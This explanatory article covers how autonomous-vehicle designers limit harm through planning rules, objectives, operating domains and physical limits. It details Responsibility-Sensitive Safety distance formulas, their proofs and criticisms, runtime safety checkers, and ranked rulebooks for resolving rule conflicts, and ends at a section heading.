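# How limits on goals, rules and resources bound the harm autonomous vehicles can cause

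## How a driverless car decides what to do, and where limits can be placed

In a driverless car, hardware and software called the automated driving system do all of the driving, with nobody at the wheel to correct a mistake. The best-known users of these systems are robotaxi companies, which sell rides within chosen parts of a city. One of them, Waymo, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and had passed 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

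A car can kill someone in a second or two of bad driving, so designers limit what it can do as well as trying to make it drive well. They write rules that its plans must satisfy, choose its software's objective, restrict the roads and weather it can drive in, and fix physical properties such as its mass, power and battery capacity.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the six-level scale that engineers and regulators use to describe how much of the driving a system does. At Level 0 a person does everything. At Level 1 a feature handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while the person watches the road. A Level 3 system watches the road itself, but a person must stay ready to take over. A Level 4 system doesn't need that person because it deals with its own failures, but it works only in limited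 conditions. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) gives the example of a feature that drives inside a mapped boundary around a city centre. Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel are Level 4 systems. Level 5 would remove the limit on conditions. The levels describe who does which task and don't measure skill or safety. Each level applies to the feature in use, so the same car can be at Level 2 on one trip and Level 4 on the next.

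### One decision, from the sensors to the brakes

A robotaxi is travelling at 25 miles per hour along a street with one lane in each direction. A delivery van has stopped ahead with its hazard lights on, filling most of the lane. The robotaxi can wait behind the van or cross the centre line to go round it.

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes any autonomous machine as repeating a cycle in which it senses its surroundings, builds an understanding of them, decides what to do and acts. For cars, engineers usually treat prediction as a separate step, because so much of driving depends on what other people do next.

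The car first senses its surroundings. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a different job for each sensor. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, supplies the three-dimensional shape of the van. Cameras pick up its hazard lights and any lettering. Radar measures speed and still works in heavy rain or fog. A detailed stored map adds the lane layout, which leaves more computing power for whatever is new on the street that day.

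Recognition turns these readings into a picture of the scene, such as a stationary van 40 metres ahead and a cyclist approaching in the other lane. McDermid and colleagues call this picture the world model. Every later step relies on this model, so the planner cannot take into account a person missing from it.

The car then predicts what each road user will do over the next few seconds. Waiting takes very little time if the van's driver is about to pull away, but could take half an hour if the driver is unloading a sofa. *DriveFoundry* (2026), a paper on training driving models, includes a similar worked example in which a second car is moving beside a parked minivan. The written reasoning is to keep the lane, slow down and yield until the space clears. The answer to a follow-up question, about someone opening the minivan's door towards the road, is to wait if the door blocks the way and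 to watch for a person stepping out.

The planner now chooses a path and a speed. Its output is often a list of waypoints, each a position (x, y) that the car should reach at a set time. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a second format, a pair of curves giving the car's speed and the curvature of its path over the same period. Some planners generate many trajectories that the car could physically follow, score each one and take the best. On this street, the candidates would include stopping gently behind the van and crossing the centre line to pass it, either slowly or fast.

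Finally, a controller converts the chosen trajectory into steering, throttle and brake settings, each within the range the hardware allows. The car moves, the sensors take new readings, and the cycle starts again a fraction of a second later.

### Where learned networks do the work

Engineers used to build this chain from separate modules, with many hand-written rules inside them. In *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain that people can inspect a modular system piece by piece, but errors accumulate as each module passes its results to the next. If the detector places the van half a metre too far to the left, the predictor and the planner both use the wrong position.

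The main alternative is end-to-end learning, in which one neural network takes in sensor data and outputs a trajectory or control commands, and training adjusts the whole network together. Often the network learns by imitating recorded human driving. Good drivers seldom get into bad positions, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from them. A small error can carry the car into a state that training never covered, where the next error is likely to be larger. Dangerous events are also scarce in the recordings because they are scarce on the road. Reinforcement learning, in which the network drives in simulation and receives rewards or penalties for what it does, helps with both problems.

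Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design between the modular and single-network approaches. One large network quickly combines camera, lidar and radar data. A second, derived from Google's Gemini model and trained on images and text, interprets unusual scenes more slowly. If a van were on fire, the lane beside it might be physically clear, but the second network could still signal the car to turn around. Both networks feed a third, which predicts other road users' behaviour and generates the car's trajectory. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said the fast network is needed because "milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car.

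Tesla and Wayve, a British developer, present their systems as single networks. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, has said the company gave up its explicit modules because it found human values very hard to codify. These systems may differ less from Waymo's than the marketing suggests. Waymo also trains its three networks together, and Understanding AI points out that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Axios regarded the question as open, and Waymo would benefit commercially if regulators agreed with Thirumalai.

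The design of the driving software affects how limits can be imposed. A rule about keeping clear of pedestrians needs a list of pedestrians to apply to. Waymo's networks output explicit objects and lane positions alongside their internal numbers, partly so that other software can check a trajectory against them. If a network outputs only steering and braking commands, a second system has to perceive the street independently to identify pedestrians. NVIDIA sells driving software that works this way, pairing an end-to-end network with a safety-certified perception and planning stack.

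### Four places to put a limit

Rules act on the planner's candidate trajectories. A hard constraint is a condition that a plan must meet to be allowed at all, whatever else the plan would gain. A soft constraint carries a penalty, which other gains can outweigh. In symbols, the planner looks for the plan p that minimises

J(p) + w × v(p), subject to d(p) ≥ d_min

Here J(p) is the ordinary cost of the plan, including lost time, and v(p) measures how far it breaks the soft rule, at a price w. The hard rule is the part after the comma: d(p) is the smallest gap that the plan leaves to any person or vehicle, and d_min is the smallest gap allowed. (Safe-distance formulas calculate such minimum gaps from the vehicles' speeds.)

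The centre line shows why designers need both. Under a hard rule against crossing it, the robotaxi would sit behind the van for as long as the van stayed. If crossing instead carries a penalty of 30 points and each second of waiting a penalty of 1, the planner will wait when the van is predicted to leave within 30 seconds. Otherwise it will go round, provided that the car can keep the required gap to the cyclist. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) takes a related approach and ranks its rules, with collision avoidance at the top and lane markings below it. The collision rule requires the car to stay out of a rectangle of 10 by 4 metres around each other vehicle. In the paper's test with a double-parked vehicle, enough of the lane was free for the car to pass without leaving it.

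Waymo applies rules a second time, after planning. A separate validation layer on board, which Waymo calls "a hard backstop", checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic law. A plan that fails the check goes no further, but the layer is AI-based, so the check can be wrong. In its account, Waymo gives no figure for how often the layer rejects a plan.

The objective determines which permitted plan the car follows. If it counted only arrival time, the best plan would be to pass the van at full speed with the smallest legal gap. Designers can add penalties for closeness, harsh braking and speed near places where a person could be hidden. The best-scoring plan is then to pass slowly and leave a wide gap, even though the rules don't require it. In a learned system, designers do much of this through the rewards used in training, and engineers may find it hard to trace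 the effect on any single decision.

Limits on operating conditions apply before the planner does anything. Engineers specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system should work. If it excludes this street or tonight's weather, the robotaxi never encounters the van. The limit still applies during the trip, so if thick fog arrives while the car is waiting, the system may have to end the trip safely.

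Physical limits come last in the chain and need no software. The planner cannot exceed the motor's maximum power or the battery's charge, and it cannot change the car's mass. Unlike rules and objectives, these limits do not depend on the world model. If recognition misses the person standing behind the van, the rule about pedestrians is not triggered and the objective adds no penalty. A lighter car still hits that person with less energy than a heavier one at the same speed.

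### Frequency and severity

ISO (2022), the International Organization for Standardization, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The simplest combination is multiplication. If dangerous events of type i happen fᵢ times per million miles and each causes harm sᵢ on average, the expected harm per million miles is the sum over all types:

H = Σ fᵢ × sᵢ

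One crash that kills ten people adds as much to the sum as ten crashes that kill one person each, though the public may not see them as equally bad. The sum is still a useful way to sort the limits.

Rules mainly reduce how often collisions happen. A car that keeps its distance has fewer collisions, but a distance rule does little to reduce injuries once the gap has closed. The planner's objective also mostly affects frequency, although a planner that cannot avoid a collision can still choose the one at the lowest speed. Operating limits make dangerous events rarer by keeping the car out of situations it handles badly. Limits on mass and power mainly reduce the severity of collisions. Battery charge fits this division between frequency and severity least well. It limits how far a car can travel before recharging, and so how many chances it has to do harm, but it does not make any given crash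 less severe.

Speed affects both factors, whichever kind of limit controls it. Suppose a person steps out from behind the van 10 metres ahead, the car starts to brake half a second later, and braking slows it by 6 metres per second every second. At 15 miles per hour, the car stops in about 7 metres and doesn't hit the person. At 25, it would need 16 metres to stop, so it hits the person at about 19 miles per hour. Slowing down before the van therefore prevents this collision. If the person had stepped out 5 metres ahead, the slower car would still have hit them, but the impact would have been much less severe, because its energy grows with the square of the speed.

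### Broken parts, and working systems that are not good enough

Two international standards cover different causes of dangerous behaviour. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a sensor that fails or a programming error that corrupts a brake command. It is based on the assumption that the car would be safe if everything worked as intended.

That is a large assumption for a robotaxi. Its companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers harm that cars do when nothing has broken, and traces it to two sources. The specification may have a gap, as when nobody wrote down what the car should do if the van's driver waves it past. Or the system may perform too poorly for the task, as when a working camera and a correctly installed network still mistake the van's open white door for sky. ISO gives the example of an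 emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a highway, even though every component works as built. ISO calls the circumstance that sets off such a weakness a triggering condition.

McDermid and colleagues further divide these cases by whether the error arises in the world model, because the remedies differ. Better sensors or training data may fix errors in the world model, but other errors would remain even if that model were perfect. For example, the system could correctly detect an oncoming cyclist and still pull out, because its objective sets too small a penalty for forcing a cyclist to brake.

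Many triggering conditions are edge cases, meaning rare or unusual situations that the design or the tests did not cover properly. Waymo gives the examples of a vehicle suddenly cutting across three lanes of a freeway and a police officer directing traffic by hand around a collision. A fleet that drives millions of miles a week routinely encounters one-in-a-million events.

Faults are easier to deal with than unexpected situations. Engineers can list a car's components, work out how each might fail and fit a backup, but they cannot list everything that might happen on a street. ISO 21448 therefore includes functional restrictions among its remedies. If the car handles a situation badly and nobody can fix that yet, the developer can keep the car out of it. The standard also covers the risk that remains in scenarios nobody has identified. The developer has to estimate that risk and include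 the estimate in the safety case, the structured argument that the car is acceptably safe to release.

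## Rules that keep a safe distance

A hard rule about gaps can't set the same minimum everywhere, because ten metres is plenty in a car park and far too little on a motorway. The best-known way to calculate the minimum is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas from the Israeli company Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out to express the legal duty of care mathematically. Careful drivers prepare for other people's reasonable mistakes, but not for everything others could conceivably do, since that would make driving impossible. RSS specifies which mistakes count as reasonable and how much room to leave for them.

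The model has five rules. A car must not hit the car in front, and it must not cut in recklessly. It must not take the right of way unless others give it. It must be careful where it cannot see. It must also avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

### The following distance, term by term

When a car brakes as hard as it can, the car behind it in the same lane must have left enough room to stop without hitting it. RSS calculates how far each car travels before it stops, using pessimistic assumptions about both cars.

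The rear car needs some time to notice and react, the response time ρ. At speed v_r it covers v_r × ρ metres in that time. In the worst case it was speeding up when the front car braked, at its greatest acceleration a, which adds ½aρ² metres and leaves it travelling at v_r + aρ. Then it brakes. A car that slows at a constant rate b from speed v covers v²/2b metres before it stops. For the rear car, the formula uses b_min, the gentlest braking that the rules permit in an emergency. The front car also moves forward while it stops, by v_f²/2b_max, where b_max is the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect from it. The rear car can use that stretch of road, so the formula subtracts it:

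d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_min − v_f² / 2b_max

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour). The response time is half a second, the maximum acceleration is 2 m/s², the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car must then stay 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres behind, which is almost exactly the gap given by the two-second rule for human drivers.

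The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Required gap |
|---|---|
| No change | 40.4 m |
| Front car brakes at only 4 m/s² | 15.4 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| Response takes a full second | 56.5 m |
| Front car stops instantly | 65.4 m |

Assuming that the front car brakes more gently shortens the required gap by 25 metres, but it doesn't change how hard that car can actually brake. Suppose the rear car follows at 15.4 metres and reacts as slowly and brakes as gently as the formula allows. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², they collide about 2.2 seconds later with a closing speed of nearly 12 m/s. The guarantee therefore holds only if the front car never brakes harder than b_max. Setting b_max very high would be safer, but as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out, the car would then have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were already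 stationary, which would make normal traffic impossible.

Response time also affects the safe distance. In the example, an extra half second of delay adds 16 metres. This matters especially if some of the driving software runs on computers outside the car. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the model to this arrangement.

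### What the car must do when a gap is too small

A safe distance is useful only if the car also has a rule for what to do when the gap becomes too small. RSS calls this rule the proper response. During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate at more than a. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still too small, it must stay stopped.

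Under RSS, the front car has no duty to speed up and make room for the car behind. This is deliberate, because a car in the middle of a queue might otherwise have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car in front at the same moment. Without that duty, the software can calculate the acceleration each neighbouring car allows separately, then apply the strictest limit. This takes little computation, however many cars there are.

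For two cars heading towards each other, as when a robotaxi crosses the centre line to pass a parked van, the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances. RSS assumes gentler braking by the car in its own lane. If both cars are travelling at 10 m/s, and the formula assumes braking of 3 m/s² by the oncoming car and 4 m/s² by the robotaxi, they need about 46 metres between them.

A lengthwise rule alone would make overtaking impossible, because cars in neighbouring lanes are often level with each other. RSS therefore also sets a safe sideways distance. It assumes that both cars drift towards each other during the response time, as sharply as the model allows, and then brake sideways until neither is moving sideways. The sideways gap is safe if a small margin would still remain. A situation counts as dangerous only when both the lengthwise and the sideways gaps are too small.

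What each car must do depends on whether the sideways gap or the front-to-back gap became too small last. A car that drifts out of its lane and gets too close to one beside it must stop drifting. If two cars were already in line and the rear one got too close, it must brake.

At junctions, a car without priority must be able to stop before it enters the other car's path. A car with priority must sometimes stop too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car that is stuck in the middle of a junction after its light has turned red, while a second car approaches with a green light and enough distance to stop. The second car must stop, and it is responsible for the crash if it doesn't.

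### Road users that the car cannot see

A car pulling out from behind a wall can't measure the speed of traffic it can't see. RSS lets it assume a maximum speed for that traffic, for example 60 km/h on a street where the legal limit is 30. It can then edge forward slowly enough to be safe from any hidden car going no faster than the assumed maximum.

Children behind parked cars are a harder case. To be ready for a child running out at 10 km/h at the worst possible moment, the car could not exceed 1 m/s, which is slower than walking pace, even when passing 5 metres from the parked cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this as too defensive and substitute a weaker rule. The car is not responsible for hitting the child if it does not accelerate once the child is visible, brakes as soon as the response time is over, and has a lower average speed than the child between the sighting and the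 collision.

From these conditions they derive a speed that is always acceptable at a sideways distance of x metres from the hiding place:

v_max = b_min × (√(ρ² + 2x/b_min) − ρ)

With the response time and braking from the earlier example, the rule limits the car to 4.6 m/s (about 10 miles per hour) at 5 metres and 2.5 m/s at 2 metres. Both speeds are low, but a collision can still happen at either. The rule also determines who is to blame if one does.

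### Why obedient cars never cause a crash

The central claim of RSS is that a car which follows its rules will never cause a crash. The argument is a proof by induction, which shows that something is true at the start and stays true after every step. The car starts from a standstill or with safe gaps all round. While the gaps are safe, there is no collision. If a gap becomes too small, the car begins the proper response at once, and the formula for d_min ensures that this response always ends with a safe gap or a stationary car. The same reasoning then applies again. The software therefore only has to check the current situation and doesn't need to simulate future traffic.

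In RSS, a car causes a crash only if it failed to make the proper response. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others close on every side, can do nothing to stop one of them from swerving into it, and RSS does not promise that it can. By definition, every crash has at least one responsible party, so there would be no crashes if everyone obeyed the rules. This is a consequence of the definitions, not a prediction about real roads.

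The proof also assumes that the car has the correct position and speed of every road user, that its brakes deliver at least b_min, and that the car in front brakes no harder than b_max.

Mobileye's researchers wrote their proofs by hand, some of them only as sketches. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, restated the basic definitions more precisely and found a couple of problems and inconsistencies. None of the nine automatic verification tools they looked at could even express the problem.

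In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, to prove that the lengthwise rules prevent collisions, both for cars going the same way and for cars approaching head-on. They also proved that the distances are the smallest that work, since any shorter starting gap leads to a crash in some worst case. Their proof does not cover the sideways rule, because it relies on cars stopping before they reverse direction, and a car can reverse its sideways drift without stopping. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) provides a framework for proving that a control strategy is safe at intersections, and the resulting condition was not overly cautious in the paper's experiments.

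Even a correct proof applies only to the cases it describes. The original proof and Strauss and Mitsch's version both assume that b_min is smaller than b_max, so that the rear car may brake less sharply than the front one. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) considered a rear car with better brakes. The formula compares where the two cars stop, so it misses a collision that happens while they are still slowing down.

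Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², with everything else as in the earlier example. The rear car needs a gap of about 1.9 metres, because it gains 0.75 metres on the front car during its response time and another 1.1 metres before it slows to the front car's speed. The formula, however, gives a negative number, which would allow the cars to start bumper to bumper. Koopman and colleagues extended the formula to cover such cases.

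### Comparing the rules with real crashes

A proof can't show that the rules match what people regard as careful driving. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* applies RSS to 37 pre-crash situations listed by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. These situations account for about 99.4% of crashes involving light vehicles. Mobileye worked through them in groups to determine who would be responsible under RSS.

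Many of the answers are unsurprising. The list separates crashes in which the vehicle ahead was accelerating, driving slowly, slowing down or stopping, but under RSS the rear driver is responsible in all of them. When a driver turns left across oncoming traffic without priority, however, the oncoming driver takes all the blame under RSS if they had enough room to stop and didn't. Mobileye concedes that most people would also blame the driver who turned. It argues that RSS may be too hard on a car with priority but will never excuse a self-driving car that a human would blame.

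Mobileye did this exercise on paper, with no software driving a car. It also left out scenarios without a second road user, such as mechanical failure, loss of control and hitting a stationary object. The results suggest that the rules assign blame sensibly in most crashes between road users. They don't show how many of those crashes a car would avoid by following the rules, and they provide no evidence for the company's stated belief that its cars would be responsible for a thousand times fewer crashes than human drivers.

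### Who chooses the assumptions

Some of the numbers in the formula are very hard to know. Koopman and colleagues list reasons why a car might stop faster or slower than expected. The driver in front may have fitted better brakes or tyres. The rear car may have wet brakes after driving through a puddle, or it may be going downhill. In snow, the front car might brake on a cleared strip of tarmac while the rear car, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice.

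Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe distance for two cars at 25 m/s under different braking assumptions. It ranged from 1.4 metres, when the rear car had excellent brakes and the front car had poor ones, to 727 metres, when the rear car was on ice and the front car was on a good surface. Keeping 727 metres back on a dry summer day would be unacceptable, so they propose dividing the operating conditions into many small sets, each with its own worst case, and having the car switch between them as the road and weather change. The safety proof then holds within each set, but the car can still select the wrong set. Intel, which owned Mobileye, paid for this research and employed one of its authors.

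Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the values, since they determine what every driver may assume about everyone else. The IEEE Working Group for ADS (automated driving system) Behavioral Safety did part of this work in the standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022. It lists the minimum assumptions that developers must consider about other people's reasonably foreseeable behaviour in a set of common scenarios. The standard applies to safety models in general, not just RSS. A companion guide, IEEE 3321-2024, explains how developers can find suitable values or ranges and check them.

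A developer can follow both documents and still have an unsafe car. The standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction, and it expressly does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. An IEEE amendment approved in 2025 keeps both limitations. The arrangement does at least make disagreements more specific. For example, if a robotaxi runs into the back of a van, investigators can compare the van's actual braking with the value the developer assumed.

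### A simple checker beside a complex planner

Nobody can prove much about a neural network with billions of parameters. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) avoids this problem because its rules don't depend on how the planner works. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) treats each rule as a condition that software can check, paired with a response that is safe whenever the condition holds when the response begins.

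This pair fits a design called the simplex architecture. The complex planner drives most of the time, while a much simpler backup controller can do little except carry out the proper response. A decision module keeps checking the condition. When the condition fails, the module switches control to the backup, and it returns control to the planner once the condition holds again with some margin. Engineers only need to prove that the simple parts are safe, so they can replace the planner without repeating the proof.

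Strauss and Mitsch tested the monitor in simulation with a deliberately faulty rear car, which kept accelerating for one step after it should have started braking. The monitor raised an alarm at that step. Braking properly then would have prevented the collision, but the faulty controller kept driving, and the car hit the one in front.

Waymo's onboard validation layer serves a similar purpose to a Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) check but uses AI. The RSS check is easier to inspect because it needs only a few lines of arithmetic.

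Control barrier functions are another way to supervise a planner. Engineers choose a function h of the car's state that is positive when the car is safe and zero at the edge of danger, such as the actual gap minus the required gap. They then require that

dh/dt ≥ −k × h

where k is a positive constant. The closer the car comes to the edge, the more slowly it may approach it. If k is 0.5 per second and the car has 10 metres to spare, the margin may shrink by at most 5 metres per second. With 2 metres to spare, the limit is 1 metre per second. A small program looks for the command closest to the planner's choice that satisfies the inequality. The correction is therefore gradual, whereas RSS leaves the planner free until the threshold and then demands braking. The difficulty lies in finding a function h for which a permitted command always exists, given the car's limited brakes and grip.

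Reachability analysis software calculates everywhere that each road user could be over the next few seconds and rejects any plan that would take the car into an area while another road user could be there. This suits curved roads and odd junctions, where it is hard to write a simple formula. But the areas grow quickly. If a car can speed up at 2 m/s² and brake at 8 m/s², its possible positions span 5 metres after one second and 20 metres after two. The software also has to recalculate the areas during the drive, whereas Strauss and Mitsch do most of the work in advance.

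The two methods can share assumptions. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes work by Althoff and colleagues in which the reachable areas exclude any behaviour for which the other driver alone would be to blame. Their guarantee is much like that of RSS and has a horizon of one or two seconds.

### Caution, missed objects and blame

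Mobileye says that RSS does not make cars timid. *Vision Zero* (2019), another of its papers, presents the model as a way to drive with agility, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say readers can put reasonable values into the formulas and see that ordinary manoeuvres remain legal. The worked example partly supports this, since driving instructors recommend a two-second gap. In heavy traffic, though, many people leave less than that, and a car that keeps 40 metres clear leaves room for others to move in. Each time one does, the robotaxi has to drop back.

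*ScenePilot* (2026), which presents a method for generating difficult test situations, describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative. That caution suits cars on public roads, but the method searches for crashes that are only just avoidable, so it uses a looser version based on physical limits. Evidently, a car can break an RSS rule and still be able to avoid a crash.

The sudden change from safe to unsafe has also drawn criticism. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) replays a dangerous encounter with a reference model in place of the tested car to see whether a competent driver would have coped. Its main reference model brakes gradually, which is closer to how drivers behave, and RSS is only an additional check.

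Missed objects are a more serious weakness than excessive caution. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that even the rule against hitting the car in front can't guarantee safety if the vehicle doesn't detect that car, as has happened in some real crashes.

To guard against sensing errors, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three separate sensing systems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each system makes a dangerous mistake with probability p per hour, the chance that the vote goes wrong is at most 6cp², where c measures how much more often two systems fail together than chance would predict. With p at one in 100,000 and c at 1, that limit is 0.6 in a billion, which meets their target of one in a billion.

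Developers can test each system separately for about 100,000 hours instead of testing them together for a billion. But the probability of failure depends on c, which measures how much more often two systems fail together than they would by chance. If bad weather or an unusual vehicle makes joint failures a hundred times more common than chance, the probability rises to 6 in 100 million and misses the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that cameras, radar and lidar fail for different reasons, which is plausible, but they don't measure c. Rare failures that two sensors share are also the hardest to find in 100,000 hours of data.

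The remaining objection is that a blameless car can still hurt people. If a pedestrian steps out against a red light when the car is too close to stop, the pedestrian is responsible under RSS, and a planner designed only to avoid blame would have no reason to slow down beforehand. In response, Mobileye expects a self-driving car to brake moderately when another car cuts in dangerously, even though the self-driving car did nothing wrong. Mobileye calls this a minimal evasive effort. The fifth rule goes further and requires the car to avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another.

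These duties answer the objection in principle, but the theorem guarantees only that a car that follows the rules will not be responsible for a crash. It does not establish how often the car will avoid a crash that someone else has started. Avoiding a crash can also require breaking another rule. In Mobileye's example, a car has to swerve across a lane line to miss an object that suddenly appears in front of it. The planner can do that only if its designers have decided in advance that avoiding a collision matters more than staying in the lane.

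## Ranking rules that conflict

A hard rule against crossing a solid line can leave a car stuck behind a stopped van. A soft rule, which only penalizes crossing, lets the car pass, but large enough gains elsewhere can outweigh any such penalty. If the rule about cyclists is soft too, a long enough delay will justify passing one too closely. Ranking the rules avoids both problems. The car may break a lower rule to keep a higher one, but no gain on anything ranked lower can justify breaking the higher one.

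### Rulebooks and violation scores

Engineers call a ranked set of rules a rulebook. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* and used it on self-driving cars at nuTonomy, a company owned by the parts maker Aptiv. Each rule is a function r that gives any possible outcome x a violation score r(x). A score of zero means the outcome satisfies the rule, and a higher score means a worse breach. An outcome includes the movements of the car and everyone else in the scene.

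The scores for breaking each rule must be chosen carefully, because they determine what the car does when it has to break one. If a speeding rule scores 1 for any speed above the limit and 0 otherwise, a car that is already over the limit can't improve its score by slowing down sooner. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone will brake as hard as it can. No outcome is forbidden, because every option may be bad and the car still has to do something. A top-ranked rule therefore differs from a hard constraint, which leaves the planner with no answer when every plan breaks it.

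The order is a pre-order, so it can be incomplete. One rule may outrank another, two rules may have equal rank, or the rulebook may leave their relation open. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less badly. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) explains that two older methods are special cases. Weighted sums correspond to giving all the rules equal rank, and lexicographic choice corresponds to a complete order from top to bottom.

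### Choosing between three plans

Lexicographic choice works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. A lower rule counts only between plans that tie on every higher rule. Suppose the robotaxi behind the van has three plans, with these made-up scores:

| Rule, most important first | Wait | Squeeze past in lane | Cross the solid line |
|---|---|---|---|
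| No collision (impact energy) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Don't stay blocked (1 if blocked) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave 1 m beside the van (metres short) | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Stay inside the solid line (metres over) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Take a short path (extra metres) | 0 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

All three plans do equally well on collisions. Waiting does worse on the second rule and squeezing past does worse on the third, so the car crosses the line.

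If the third and fourth rules change places, the car squeezes past instead. Censi and colleagues produced both behaviours this way, using the planner from a research car. If the rulebook doesn't rank those two rules against each other, the car may pass either way but still may not wait.

Moving the second rule below the solid-line rule makes the car wait again. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* similarly ranked its lane-line rules above a minimum speed of 2 m/s, and in one simulation the car stopped behind a stationary vehicle and stayed there. A ranking therefore lets the car pass only if somebody has decided that getting past matters more than the line.

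A strict ranking can also give too much weight to tiny differences. If the top rule scored the estimated probability of a collision, two plans would almost never tie, and a difference of one in a billion would override every lower rule. Designers can avoid this by giving a score of zero to any plan that keeps the car more than a set distance from anything it could hit, or by treating very small differences as ties. Either way, they have to choose a threshold, and that choice affects the car's behaviour as much as the order of the rules does.

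### Finding the best plan in a tenth of a second

A real planner chooses among a vast number of trajectories several times a second. If a plan can either keep or break each of N rules, there are 2^N combinations. With three rules, the best combination keeps all of them, the next best keeps the first and second, the next keeps the first and third, the next keeps only the first, and so on down to none. A planner could go down this list, running an optimisation for each combination to see whether the car can physically achieve it. In the worst case, it would have to run 64 optimisations for six rules and over a million for twenty.

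*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* replaces the list with a single reward that is always higher for a better-ranked plan:

R = Σ (a^(N−i+1) × sᵢ + ρᵢ / N)

Here sᵢ is 1 if the plan keeps rule i and 0 if it doesn't, and a is a number slightly above 2. The term ρᵢ measures how comfortably the plan keeps the rule, or how badly it breaks it, on a scale from −a/2 to a/2. With three rules and a = 2.01, keeping the rules earns 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01 points, from most to least important. The top rule is worth 2.07 points more than the other two combined. The ρ terms can shift the total by at most 2.01, so they affect the ranking only among plans that keep the same rules.

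This reward has many local peaks, and an optimiser that only climbs uphill could stop at a poor one. The planner therefore works in two stages, however many rules there are. It first scores 7,776 rough trajectories, built from combinations of braking, accelerating and steering, and picks the best. It then improves that trajectory in small steps. The second stage needs a smooth reward, so curves replace the jumps from 0 to 1. The proof that the reward preserves the ranking applies exactly only to the version with jumps.

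On a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, planning took about a tenth of a second on average in six simulated scenarios, and never more than 0.14 seconds. When the car was going too fast to stop behind a stationary vehicle, it crossed a dashed line into the next lane if there was a gap. If there was no gap, it crossed a solid line onto the shoulder. The planner used the same settings in every scenario, apart from a stop-sign rule added at junctions. However, it received the other vehicles' future movements, which a real car would have to predict. The timings also come from only one run of each scenario.

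The reward also has a flaw in emergencies, because it ranks plans first by which rules they keep and only then by how badly they break the others. If every available plan ends in a collision, a plan that hits hard but stays in its lane outranks one that hits gently but crosses the line. The energy score that Censi and colleagues propose would rank the gentle impact higher.

The saving is smaller when measured against the cascade, another standard method. A cascade minimises violations of the top rule, holds that result fixed, moves to the next rule and finally optimises ordinary performance. With L levels of priority, this takes L + 1 optimisations, far fewer than 2^N. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) describes software that first tries to satisfy every rule and, if that is impossible, relaxes groups of rules in order of priority.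 The software can also assess a completed drive, which fails if the software finds a trajectory that would have broken the ranked rules less.

### When penalty weights can replace a ranking

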